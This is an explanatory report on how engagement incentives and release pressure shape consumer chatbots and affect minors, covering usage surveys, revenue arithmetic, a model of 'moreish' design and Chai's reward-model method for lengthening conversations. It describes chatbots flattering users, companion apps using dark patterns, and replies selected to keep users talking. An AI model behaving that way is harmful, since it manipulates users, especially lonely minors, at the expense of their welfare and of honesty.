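# Engagement, release speed and child safety in consumer AI chatbots: how commercial incentives shape the product

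## What is engagement optimisation, and how many minors use chatbots?

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The present generation dates from late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google (Gemini), Microsoft (Copilot), Meta (Meta AI), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok) now offer rivals, and smaller firms such as Character.AI offer chatbots that play a character or a friend. Most minors polled in the United States and Britain have tried at least one chatbot. Here, a minor is anyone under 18, a teenager is 13 to 17, and a child is under 13.

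Engagement is how much and how often people use a product. Engagement optimisation means choosing or training a product's behaviour to raise measured engagement. Social networks and video games did this long before chatbots. With a chatbot, though, a company can adjust the conversation itself, including how warm the replies sound and whether they end in a question.

### Measuring engagement

Companies most often quote daily and weekly active users, the number of different people who use a product at least once in a day or a week. Retention is the share of new users who are still using the product a set number of days later, often 30. Churn is the share of paying users who cancel in a given period. Measures of depth of use include minutes per day, messages sent, and mean conversation length (the average number of user messages in a conversation).

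These measures can rank the same products differently. The following example uses two invented products and assumes that each person has one conversation on any day they use the product.

| | Homework helper | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly active users | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Daily active users | 200,000 | 60,000 |
| Retention after 30 days | 30% | 15% |
| Mean conversation length | 5 messages | 40 messages |
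| User messages per day | 1,000,000 | 2,400,000 |

The homework helper has more users and higher retention. The companion app has longer conversations and more total messages, and 60% of its weekly users use it on any given day, compared with 20% for the homework helper. A team told to raise weekly users would look for new audiences, while a team told to raise messages would try to lengthen existing conversations.

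Averages can also mislead, because a small group of very heavy users can raise them. If 95 out of 100 conversations stop after five messages and the other five run to 200, the mean is almost 15 messages.

Estimates of audience size also depend on the time period measured. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) puts the worldwide audience of English-language companion apps at over 16 million people a day and 68 million a month, which implies that roughly a quarter of the month's users use the apps on a typical day.

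### From base model to release

Developers start with a base model, which is trained on an enormous collection of books, websites and other writing to predict the next fragment of text. A base model can continue a passage but is poor at conversation. If a user types a question, it may produce more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good replies. Then they collect judgements from paid raters or users about which of two replies is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a score. The chatbot produces many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

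The score can represent almost anything a company has data on. It may measure accuracy or courtesy, and some developers have based reward models on conversation length. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for lawmakers by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), attributes sycophancy to this stage of training. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

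Before release, the company runs safety tests. Single-turn tests use one prompt, while multi-turn tests use a conversation of several exchanges and take longer to write and grade. Companies also use red teaming, in which testers try to make the model behave badly. No set of tests covers everything, because replies vary from one run to the next and, as JCOTS notes, even developers cannot know in advance how a chatbot will answer. A company has to decide how long to keep testing and how serious a problem must be to delay the launch.

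Many changes also go through an A/B test, in which the company gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their behaviour. Suppose 50,000 people get the current version and another 50,000 get a candidate with slightly warmer replies. A week later, 41% of the first group and 42% of the second are still using the product. With groups that large, a gap of one percentage point is unlikely to be due to chance. The candidate does better on this measure, but the test doesn't show why the extra 500 people came back.

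After release, companies replace a chatbot's underlying model, rewrite the standing instructions behind every conversation and add features such as memory, often under the same product name. A small change may get lighter checks than a new model would. JCOTS warns that a chatbot's behaviour can differ so much between 2022 and 2024 that older research findings may be unreliable.

### Assistants, companions and social-network chatbots

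General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude handle tasks ranging from homework to computer code. Companies sell companion apps such as Character.AI, Replika and Nomi as a friend, partner or character to talk to. Meta, Snapchat and TikTok have their own chatbots, which people can come across while using a social network for something else.

People also use general assistants as companions. JCOTS cites a 2025 British survey in which 79% of the 13- to 17-year-olds questioned had used an AI "companion", and they preferred ChatGPT. It also cites a finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support had used a product marketed for companionship. JCOTS concludes that a law aimed only at companion apps would make little sense. The distinction still has some value, because in a study described in the same report, general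 assistants responded appropriately to simulated adolescent mental-health emergencies more than 80% of the time, compared with 22% for companion apps.

### How many minors use chatbots

The most detailed figures on American teenagers come from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation that recruits its panel mainly by random sampling of home addresses. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports Pew's first measurement of teenagers' overall chatbot use. Two later American surveys by Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's online safety, include children as young as nine. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) covers AI of every kind, and *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) covers AI as part of young people's wider media use. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use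 AI chatbots* (NPR, 2026) adds a survey of school students by the JED Foundation, a mental-health group.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, announced its latest results in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) gives more detail about them. *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots*, from the online-safety charity Internet Matters, gives an earlier British figure from the charity's 2025 survey.

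| Source | Sample | Date | Have used chatbots | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faverio and Sidoti | 1,458 US teenagers, 13–17 | Sept–Oct 2025 | 64% | about 3 in 10 daily |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US minors, 9–17 | March 2026 | 67% | 24% daily (any AI) |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | 1,211 US minors, 9–17 | published Oct 2026 | 65% (AI in free time) | weekly: 47% of teenagers, 26% of ages 9–12 |
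| NPR, on the JED survey | 5,500 US students, 9–17 | published Oct 2026 | 90% | not given |
| Children of the Digital Age, on the Ofcom survey | 2,004 UK minors, 8–17 | Aug–Sept 2026 | 81% in past six months | 35% of users daily |
| Internet Matters | 1,000 UK minors | 2025 | 64% | not given |

Three of the American surveys found usage rates of around two-thirds, but they cover different ages. Among teenagers alone, use appears to be rising. Pew found a rate of 64% in autumn 2025, and by March 2026 Common Sense Media found 71% among 13- to 15-year-olds and 77% among 16- and 17-year-olds. Some of that increase may come from differences in the surveys' wording. JED's figure of 90% is well above the rest.

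*Children of the Digital Age* gives the British figure of 81% as a share of internet users aged 8 to 17, but Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives it as a share of those aged 11 to 17. Either way, chatbot use is more common among minors than among British adults, 64% of whom use chatbots. If 35% of young users are on a chatbot every day, as Telecompaper reports, daily users make up about 28% of the whole age group, close to Pew's result for American teenagers.

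Many children start using chatbots well before their teens. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that 36% of nine-year-olds, 55% of eleven-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. Both children and teenagers who had used AI the day before the survey had spent about an hour with it.

In Faverio and Sidoti's survey, 59% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT, compared with 23% for Gemini, 20% for Meta AI, 14% for Copilot, 9% for Character.AI and 3% for Claude. In homes with incomes under $75,000, 14% of teenagers used Character.AI, double the share in better-off homes.

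That 9% is much smaller than a figure often cited in debates about companion apps. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey, which found that 72% of American teenagers had interacted with AI companions, 52% at least a few times a month and 13% daily. Character.AI is only one such app, but the others are unlikely to account for the whole difference. If American teenagers, like the British ones above, count ChatGPT as a companion, the 72% measures a way of using chatbots and is weak evidence about the market for companion apps.

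Schoolwork is one of the most common uses of chatbots among minors. In the same Pew survey, 57% of teenagers had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). In the Ofcom survey, 53% of British users mentioned schoolwork or homework.

Estimates of personal use vary far more. McClain and colleagues found that 12% of teenagers, or about a fifth of those who use chatbots, had sought emotional support or advice from one. Ofcom found that 9% of users used them for company or someone to talk to. Common Sense Media found that 37% of the minors who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. In the JED survey, nearly two-thirds of students used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Broader questions produce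 higher figures. A pupil who asks ChatGPT for reassurance before a chemistry test would fit JED's category but might never describe that as seeking company. Ofcom's 9% is probably closer to the share who treat a chatbot as a friend, and the higher figures are probably closer to the share who have ever brought it a personal worry.

In the Common Sense Media survey, 17% of minors who had used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age. Only a third of that 17% had told a trusted adult.

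### Providers' age limits

The usual minimum age is 13. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), an audit of five popular chatbots, records that the privacy policies of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity all exclude children under 13, though Google makes an exception for supervised accounts approved by a parent. These policies admit teenagers as ordinary users. The age threshold matches the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires a parent's consent before an online service knowingly collects personal information from a child under 13. It does not mean that the product has been found suitable for a 13-year-old. The limits have not kept younger children out, and none of the five chatbots in the audit blocked a user who appeared to be a child.

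### The claims in dispute

Critics of the industry argue that rewarding engagement makes products worse for minors, because features that bring a lonely 14-year-old back every evening raise engagement whether or not the visits help the child. JCOTS warns that companies whose revenue depends on engagement may put it ahead of safety. It also acknowledges that there is little evidence so far that design features cause harm across whole populations, and that a risky feature does not necessarily reflect an intent to exploit.

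The other claim is that competition pushes companies to release chatbots too early. If each company fears losing users to whichever rival launches first, it has a reason to cut weeks of testing, and the checks that would protect minors are among the easiest to shorten. In The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025), Andy Burrows, head of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, accused technology firms of rushing out too many chatbots in a battle for market share. Early release and engagement optimisation are separate problems, and either can happen without the other, since a company could take its time testing and still train for longer conversations, or ignore engagement and launch too early.

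One argument against the first claim is that people return to things that help them, so return visits are evidence of a useful product. Survey data support this argument. McClain and colleagues found that 51% of all teenagers called chatbots at least somewhat helpful for schoolwork and 3% called them little or no help, while the rest had not used them that way. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that only 11% of teenage users enjoyed AI "a lot", and that 4% of the minors surveyed named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without. One explanation the institute offers is that young people treat a chatbot as a tool, much like a search engine.

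In the Common Sense Media survey, 42% of daily AI users said a month without AI would be hard. This could mean that they value it as a tool or that they are dependent on it, and usage counts cannot show which. Better evidence would come from cases where a company deliberately raised engagement and someone checked whether users were better off afterwards.

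## When does longer use make a chatbot company more money?

Every reply a chatbot gives uses computing that the company has to pay for. An extra message is therefore profitable only if it brings in more than it costs, for instance by keeping a subscriber from cancelling or by making room for an advertisement. How often that happens depends on where the company's income comes from.

### Subscriptions

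Among the chatbots with figures available here, ChatGPT has by far the largest paying audience. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about one user in twelve. OpenAI had announced 50 million subscribers in February, excluding business plans. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports more than nine million paying business users. With those users added to the February count, the paying total has grown by roughly 70% since then rather than doubling.

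*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. If all 100 million subscribers paid $20 a month, they would account for $24 billion of that, though this is only a rough guide because prices vary by plan. Consumers on a flat monthly fee pay the same however many messages they send. OpenAI also charges outside developers by usage when they build products on its models, so extra messages in those products add income directly.

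With a flat fee, longer use can make the company more money only by keeping people subscribed longer. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 600 messages a month, and each message costs the company half a cent to answer. That leaves $20 − $3 = $17 a month. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 10 months, and the lifetime value (what the company earns from a subscriber before they leave) is $17 × 10 = $170.

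Suppose the company tunes the chatbot so that conversations run longer and messages rise by 70%, to 1,020 a month. Computing then costs $5.10 per subscriber, and the monthly margin drops to $14.90. Whether the company gains depends on churn.

| Invented case | Messages a month | Monthly margin | Monthly churn | Lifetime value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 600 | $17.00 | 10% | $170 |
| Longer conversations, same churn | 1,020 | $14.90 | 10% | $149 |
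| Longer conversations, slightly lower churn | 1,020 | $14.90 | 9% | $166 |
| Longer conversations, lower churn | 1,020 | $14.90 | 8% | $186 |
| Same conversations, lower churn | 600 | $17.00 | 8% | $213 |

Longer conversations increase profit if churn falls below $14.90 / $170, or about 8.8%. If it falls only to 9%, the product is more engaging but the company earns about $4 less per subscriber. The last row is the most profitable because people stay subscribed without writing any more than before. A flat-fee company's ideal customer values the product enough to keep paying but doesn't use it very much.

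Cheaper computing strengthens the incentive to keep subscribers talking. At three-quarters of a cent per message, the same tuning with churn at 8% would lose a little money ($154 against $155). At a tenth of a cent, churn would only have to fall below 9.8%, so almost any improvement in retention would justify longer conversations. Very long conversations weaken the incentive, because the model has to process the earlier messages again for each new reply, which raises the computing cost.

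Outsiders can't put real numbers into this formula for OpenAI because, as Forlini notes, the company is privately held and its full results are not public. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts its operating loss last quarter at $13.5 billion, which suggests that it can't ignore costs. This figure doesn't separate the cost of answering consumers from everything else.

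### Free users and advertising

About eleven in twelve ChatGPT users pay nothing. Without advertising, a free user is valuable to the company mainly as a possible subscriber. To continue the invented example, suppose a free user sends 200 messages a month, which cost $1 to answer, and has a 1% chance each month of becoming a subscriber worth $170. The expected gain is $1.70 a month, which leaves 70 cents after costs. If tuning raises messages by 70%, the cost rises to $1.70 and the expected profit falls to zero. To restore the 70-cent profit, the monthly chance of upgrading would have to rise to about 1.4%.

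Advertising changes this, because a message can then bring in revenue itself. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that ChatGPT's advertising had reached a rate of $1 billion a year less than 200 days after launch, with tens of thousands of advertisers, and described advertising as support for the free tier. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that by early December Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. A run rate scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year, so the $3 billion figure, taken just after one of the busiest shopping days of the year, probably overstates what the business will earn. The $2 billion figure is safer and amounts to about 4% of OpenAI's total.

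Advertising revenue of $2 billion a year is about 15 cents a month for each of the roughly 1.1 billion users who don't pay. At the invented cost of half a cent per message, that would cover 30 messages. Users who see advertisements bring in more than this average, since OpenAI was still opening new regions to advertisers at the end of August. Even so, advertising at this level seems more likely to offset part of the cost of free use than to make every additional message profitable.

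The way advertisers pay also matters. According to Caixin's *ChatGPT广告业务上线不足200天 年化经常性收入达10亿美元* (2026), advertisements usually appear after an answer, and advertisers pay for most of them by the click or by results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one reply in five carries an advertisement, 2% of those advertisements get a click, and each click earns $1.50. Each message then earns 0.6 cents on average, slightly more than the 0.5 cents it costs. The 140 extra messages from the tuned chatbot bring in 84 cents for 70 cents of computing. But if those messages are small talk and people click a quarter as often, they bring in only 21 cents, and the company loses 49 cents on them.

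Pay-per-click advertising rewards conversations about things people might buy and gives a company much less reason to prolong a teenager's late-night chat about a friend. If advertisers paid each time an ad appeared, longer chats would earn more money regardless of topic. This is an inference from the current pricing, which OpenAI could change.

A chatbot conversation can also earn money outside the chat. In *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy campaign group, surveyed nine companies and judged that seven (Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Snap and xAI) were confirmed or likely to be placing advertisements in AI chats, using chats to target advertisements elsewhere, or both. A company that owns a social network or a search engine could profit from an advertisement-free chat if, for example, a user mentions wanting new trainers and then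 sees an advertisement for them in another app. Repeated mentions of the trainers would be worth far less to the company than the first.

### Companion apps and in-app purchases

Companion apps often combine subscriptions with smaller purchases. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) tested five popular ones in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Following a script, a researcher signed up for each app, used the free version, then bought in-app currency and a subscription. Two researchers independently marked examples of "dark patterns", designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, and recorded 276 across the five apps. They sometimes disagreed about where ordinary marketing ended and manipulation began.

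All five apps sell or award a virtual currency, which users can spend on gifts for their character or on more or better AI-generated content. When users buy extra content, more use means more income, because each purchase can cover the cost of generating that content. Linky also lets users spend currency to draw random cards of varying rarity, which earns the company money without producing much conversation. Rauh and colleagues class these draws as gambling.

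Several of the other recorded designs make money from visits, however long the user stays. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement every time someone opens a chat, so ten short chats show ten times as many advertisements as one long chat. Replika, Linky and Paradot give currency to users who open the app each day, and Linky puts that reward on the subscription page, where users see the prices as they collect it. Paradot tells users that their character is forming memories, then asks them to upgrade when they try to read those memories. The evidence documents these designs, but the claim that the companies chose them to raise income is an inference. It is a fairly safe one when the reward appears next to the prices.

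Chai is an app where users talk to characters. In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, an interview from around early 2025, the hosts put Chai's revenue above $22 million, and its founder, William Beauchamp, reports 1.4 million daily users. If that is a year's revenue, Chai earns about $16 a year per daily user, or $1.30 a month. At half a cent per message, that would cover fewer than nine messages a day. People who use a companion app daily probably send more than that, so Chai's replies must cost much less than in the invented example.

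This may partly explain why Rauh and colleagues judged the text and images in the five apps they studied to be far below the best available. They suggested that the companies might be saving money. Chai Research says in *Applied Research* that larger models perform better but tend to cost more, and it lists several techniques for running them cheaply. It also says that "monetization and engagement" rise only when the AI gets better. So Chai tracks the two together, but it doesn't publish how much an extra minute of use adds to revenue.

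Before it has much income, a company can also use the time people spend in its app to decide what to build. Beauchamp recalls building bots for news and recipes that nobody wanted. Then his sister made a therapist bot, and the next day he found 20 active users spending an average of 20 minutes in the app. He concluded that this was what people wanted, and began looking to Instagram instead of Google as the product to learn from.

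### Training data and investors

Conversations can help a company improve its models. Chai shows each new model to about 5,000 users, who rate it, and Beauchamp says this lets a very small research team compare dozens of models a day. An extra message provides more data but no payment, and the value of each additional message probably falls quickly, since a company with millions of similar conversations learns little from one more. Users may not know whether they are contributing. Rauh and colleagues found that the apps' policies left unclear whether the companies could train on conversations, while Linky and Nomi reserved the right to use data for any purpose.

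Investors can also reward growth before a product earns a profit. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* that OpenAI has been seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That valuation is about $1,000 per weekly user, or 25 times annual revenue at the current rate. OpenAI plans to list on the stock market in 2027, so it has reason to care about any number that investors watch. But an extra message doesn't raise the count of weekly users, so getting someone back next week matters more than prolonging today's conversation.

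Recent events suggest that user numbers alone have limited influence on investors. ChatGPT's weekly audience grew by about a third between February and December, yet OpenAI had to cut the size of its funding round and the valuation it sought. Anthropic, which is strongest in sales to businesses, went public in November at a higher valuation than OpenAI was seeking, $1.5 trillion according to Landymore. Few of the teenagers in Pew's survey had used its chatbot, Claude. Investors may have relied more on user growth when these companies had less revenue to judge them by.

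### What differs for minors

Minors have little money of their own, and many can't subscribe without a parent. The law also restricts how companies can make money from minors' attention. Besides the American rule on parental consent for under-13s, the European Union's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiles of their personal data. But the Act was written for services that publish what users post, so it may not cover private conversations with a chatbot. When OpenAI announced its advertising test in January 2026, it said it would not show advertisements to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be.

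Kopp argues that rules of this kind leave large gaps because lawmakers designed them around stored records about identifiable people. A chatbot can infer what a user wants from the conversation in progress, and a company can act on that without keeping a profile. Age limits on targeting can fail similarly. If an advertiser asks only for as many clicks as possible, the ad-placement software may learn to show the ads to teenagers without being given their ages.

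If a company withholds advertising from minors, an extra message from a 14-year-old on a free account costs it money and brings in none today. A company concerned only with this quarter's income should want such users to write less, or prefer not to find out that they are 14. Two longer-term considerations might change that.

Free use by teenagers could make a company money later if it forms a habit that leads them to subscribe. Suppose a teenager uses a free chatbot from 14 to 18 at an invented cost of $1 a month, or $48 in total, and a subscriber is worth $170. The company recovers its money only if those years of free use raise the teenager's chance of later subscribing by 28 percentage points, which is a lot when one user in twelve pays. If computing costs a fifth as much, the required increase falls to under 6 points, a much more reasonable investment. A child's use can also keep a parent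 subscribed. If a parent keeps paying because the child uses the chatbot every day for homework, the child's use lowers churn just as the parent's own would.

Both are plausible, but the revenue figures above don't show either, because they don't separate minors from adults. The available evidence supports the more modest claim that a company can profit from a minor's heavy use if the minor buys in-app currency, sees advertisements or keeps a household subscription going. Otherwise, any profit depends on future revenue.

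### When engagement stops tracking welfare

Whether longer use benefits the user is a separate question from whether it benefits the company. The argument that people return to what helps them assumes, as economists traditionally have, that what people do reveals what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model mathematically what happens when that assumption fails. They had feeds of posts and videos in mind, but the model carries over fairly well to a chatbot's replies.

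The user in the model has two sets of preferences. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen. "System 2" thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of a reply to system 2, as long as it still wants something from the session.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time on something else.
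- q is the chance, after each reply, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that a reply appeals to system 1, in which case the user carries on automatically. The authors call this "moreishness", as with a bowl of crisps.

A session has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) replies on average, and each of these gives the user a net benefit of v − W. The user may then fail to stop. The second phase lasts for as long as system 1 keeps responding, on average p/(1 − p) further replies, and each one costs the user W in lost time. Adding the phases together gives:

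Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Raising p makes the session longer but the benefit smaller, while raising q increases both as long as v is greater than W. This illustration uses invented values, v = 2 and W = 1.

| Change to the product | p | q | Replies per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
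| Harder to put down | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| As hard to put down as the user will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.80 | 10 | 0 |
| More that the user wants | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |

The last two products both produce sessions of ten replies, but one leaves the user no better off than if they had never opened the app, while the other doubles the original benefit. A company that looks only at session length can't tell them apart. This problem would exist even if the company cared solely about its users' happiness, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout, and the profit motive adds another.

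They also prove that if the most engaging version of a product is strictly worse for users than the most beneficial one, the engaging version must either be more moreish or hold system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example of the latter is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spreads an answer over six messages would fit the same description.

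If p is never above some small number a, and the value of every available version lies within b of a typical value v₀, then the user loses at most 2bT + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a) when a company maximises engagement, where T is the session length that would have been best for the user. When a and b are close to zero, so is the loss. A homework helper that gives equally useful answers and does little to tempt users to stay might nearly meet these conditions. A companion app that greets users with affection and ends each reply with a question probably doesn't, although nobody has measured p for either.

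In the model, dissatisfied users can leave, because system 2 decides whether to open the app at all and stays away once the expected benefit drops below zero. As a company makes its product more moreish, engagement climbs steadily, then collapses when users quit "cold turkey". Quitting protects users from a product that makes them worse off overall, but not from one that takes away nearly all the benefit without quite driving them away. If moreishness is the only thing a company can change, maximising engagement leads it to build that second kind of product.

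OpenAI's autumn revenue shortfall gives the objection some support. Faisal attributes it to the weak reception of GPT-6.2, with consumers and businesses both spending less than the company expected in October and November. Paying customers evidently can cut their spending quickly when a product disappoints them. But these customers were reacting to quality they could see, and they had good rival products to switch to.

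In this model, users with worse alternatives tolerate longer sessions before they quit. The expected benefit equals v/(1 − q) minus W times the session length. With the values used above, a user quits once sessions pass ten replies. If the user's alternatives are worth half as much (W = 0.5), the limit rises to 20. The user still wants only five of those replies, so the unwanted part rises from 5 replies to 15. This suggests that a lonely teenager with little else to do in the evening would put up with three times as much unwanted conversation before leaving. The users who stay longest may be the ones with the fewest other options, so their long use is poor evidence that the product is good for them.

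The objection also depends on users correctly judging how much they will get out of a visit, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume they do. A 13-year-old who expects to chat for ten minutes but regularly stays for an hour misjudges this, and could keep coming back to a product that, on average, leaves them worse off. Habit formation, which the model leaves out, would weaken the protection further.

Companies could detect some of this. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest counting how many people open the app on a given day as well as how long they stay, because longer sessions combined with fewer visitors point to a product that is moreish but not very valuable. They also suggest asking users afterwards whether the time was well spent. A subscription business gets part of this information from its churn figures, but only after a delay. Beauchamp describes a 30-day retention test as "insanely slow"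 and says Chai replaced it with user feedback that takes about three hours. That feedback can show which chatbot people enjoy at the time, but Chai has to rely on it to predict who will have stopped using the chatbot a month later.

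## How are chatbots built to keep people talking?

The clearest public account of engagement optimisation in a chatbot comes from the chatbot app Chai. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe a method for making people talk for longer and come back more often, and give formulas and the results of live tests on the app's users. They argue that engagement is the proper goal of a chatbot meant for small talk, because people who enjoy a conversation will continue it.

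### Chai's method, step by step

The method starts with a way of measuring success. If D is a set of conversations and |C| is the number of messages the user sent in conversation C, the mean conversation length is:

MCL(D) = (1 / |D|) × Σ |C|, summed over every conversation C in D

Chai then needs examples of good and bad replies. Paying people to rank replies is slow and expensive, so Irvine and colleagues take the labels from what users did. They assume that the last K replies before a user stopped were not engaging and that all the earlier ones were. In a conversation with N replies, reply number i gets this label:

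yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ N − K, and yᵢ = 0 if i > N − K

(The paper's own formula puts one reply in both groups, but its explanation of K matches the version here.)

In a conversation of ten replies with K = 3, replies 1 to 7 get a 1 because the user wrote at least three more messages after each of them. Replies 8, 9 and 10 get a 0. With K = 1, only the tenth reply would get a 0.

The scoring doesn't account for why the user stopped. If the tenth reply wished the user luck in tomorrow's exam and the user went to bed, that reply and the two before it count as failures. If the chatbot had instead started a new topic and kept the user up for another half hour, the tenth reply would have counted as a success.

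Next, Chai trains a reward model on these labels. For each reply rᵢ, it estimates the chance that the reply is engaging, given the conversation so far:

R(rᵢ) = P(yᵢ = 1 | rᵢ and everything before it)

The reward model can be small. In most of the tests it had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about a fiftieth as many as the chatbot whose replies it scored.

The last step happens while the user waits. The chatbot writes N replies to the same message, the reward model scores them all, and the app sends the one with the highest score. (N here is not the number of replies in a conversation.) Suppose a user mentions a bad day at work and N = 4. The replies and scores here are invented.

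| Possible reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "Sorry to hear that." | 0.58 |
| "Get some rest. It may look better tomorrow." | 0.41 |
| "What happened? Was it your boss again?" | 0.83 |
| "Mine was bad too." | 0.66 |

The user sees only the third reply. This selection doesn't change the chatbot, which still produces the same mix of replies, but it does change which of them users see. Chai has to finish all the candidates before it can choose one, which is why, according to Latent Space, its replies appear all at once instead of word by word.

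Labels taken from users' behaviour are also plentiful. Chai said in a blog post that it was serving over 70 million replies a day, about 11 per conversation. That gave it roughly 6 million conversation endings a day to learn from, plus 14 million presses of the button for a different reply, compared with only 700,000 star ratings.

### What Chai's tests found

Irvine and colleagues tested each reward model by randomly assigning users to a chatbot that used it or to the same chatbot without one, then measuring conversation length over at least twelve hours. When a reward model beat the previous best, they ran a longer trial on new users, with at least 10,000 people in each group, and recorded who was still using the app over the next thirty days.

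The best versions raised mean conversation length by as much as 70%. Between 62,000 and 24 million training examples, each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, with no sign of levelling off. The largest dataset produced a gain of about 50%, though part of that came from letting the reward model see more of the conversation. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points, so an app with many users to supply data has an advantage that a rival can't easily match with a bigger model.

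Choosing each reply from 16 candidates instead of 4 also made conversations about 14% longer, but it roughly quadrupled the computing needed to write the candidates. Adding one second of delay cut conversation length by 3%. Chai settled on four candidates.

A thirty-day trial compared three reward models, each trained to predict something different. All figures are relative to having no reward model, so a 30% increase could mean that 13% of new users remained after thirty days instead of 10%.

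| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues write in their summary that the 70% rise in conversation length "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention, but their table doesn't support that link. The version with the 30% gain in retention favored replies that users wouldn't want to replace, and it made conversations only 17% longer. The version that lengthened conversations most favored replies that kept users typing, and it did the least for retention.

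This somewhat supports the argument that users return to what they like. If a company charges a flat monthly fee and maximises conversation length, believing that retention will follow, it could pay for many extra messages.

Irvine and colleagues didn't measure wellbeing or report a breakdown of users by age, so their trials can't show whether the extra conversation did people any good or how many of those people were minors.

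### How Chai has changed the method

Chai has since changed its measures and its models. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a paper on Chai's chatbots, defines engagement as the average time spent per visiting user, on the grounds that retention may not measure what matters. "Blending" means mixing several models in one conversation. Beauchamp, Chai's founder, told Latent Space that if one model is clever and another is funny, sending each request to one at random gives users something of both.

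In 2023, Chai only selected from its chatbot's replies. It now also uses reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself. Chai's *AI Post Training* reports continuous improvement from using ten times more computing for this stage. The training starts from a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 250 times as many as the chatbot in the 2023 tests.

The three-hour feedback described earlier depends on users choosing the better of two replies. Beauchamp acknowledges a weakness in this method, saying he could make any model "20% funnier" just by training it to swear. A higher rating may therefore reflect a superficial change. He says Chai has sometimes used separate tests for matters such as safety, but that its models do so well on them within a month that the company no longer needs them.

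Two of Beauchamp's product principles affect which characters and models users get. The first is that users should create the characters, because he could never guess what they wanted (a playground bully turned out to be popular). The second is that people's tastes are similar enough for one overall ranking of models to work well. That may be true of humor, but if a reply entertains most people and upsets a lonely 14-year-old, the 14-year-old's reaction would barely affect a ranking based on the average user.

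By early 2025, Beauchamp said a typical session lasted 90 minutes and included about 150 messages, compared with 70 minutes on TikTok. He sees this as a sign of quality, since bored users can switch to a rival within a day. He also reports that people with depression and eating disorders say the app helps them. These are anecdotes from the person selling the app, but they suggest that some heavy users value it.

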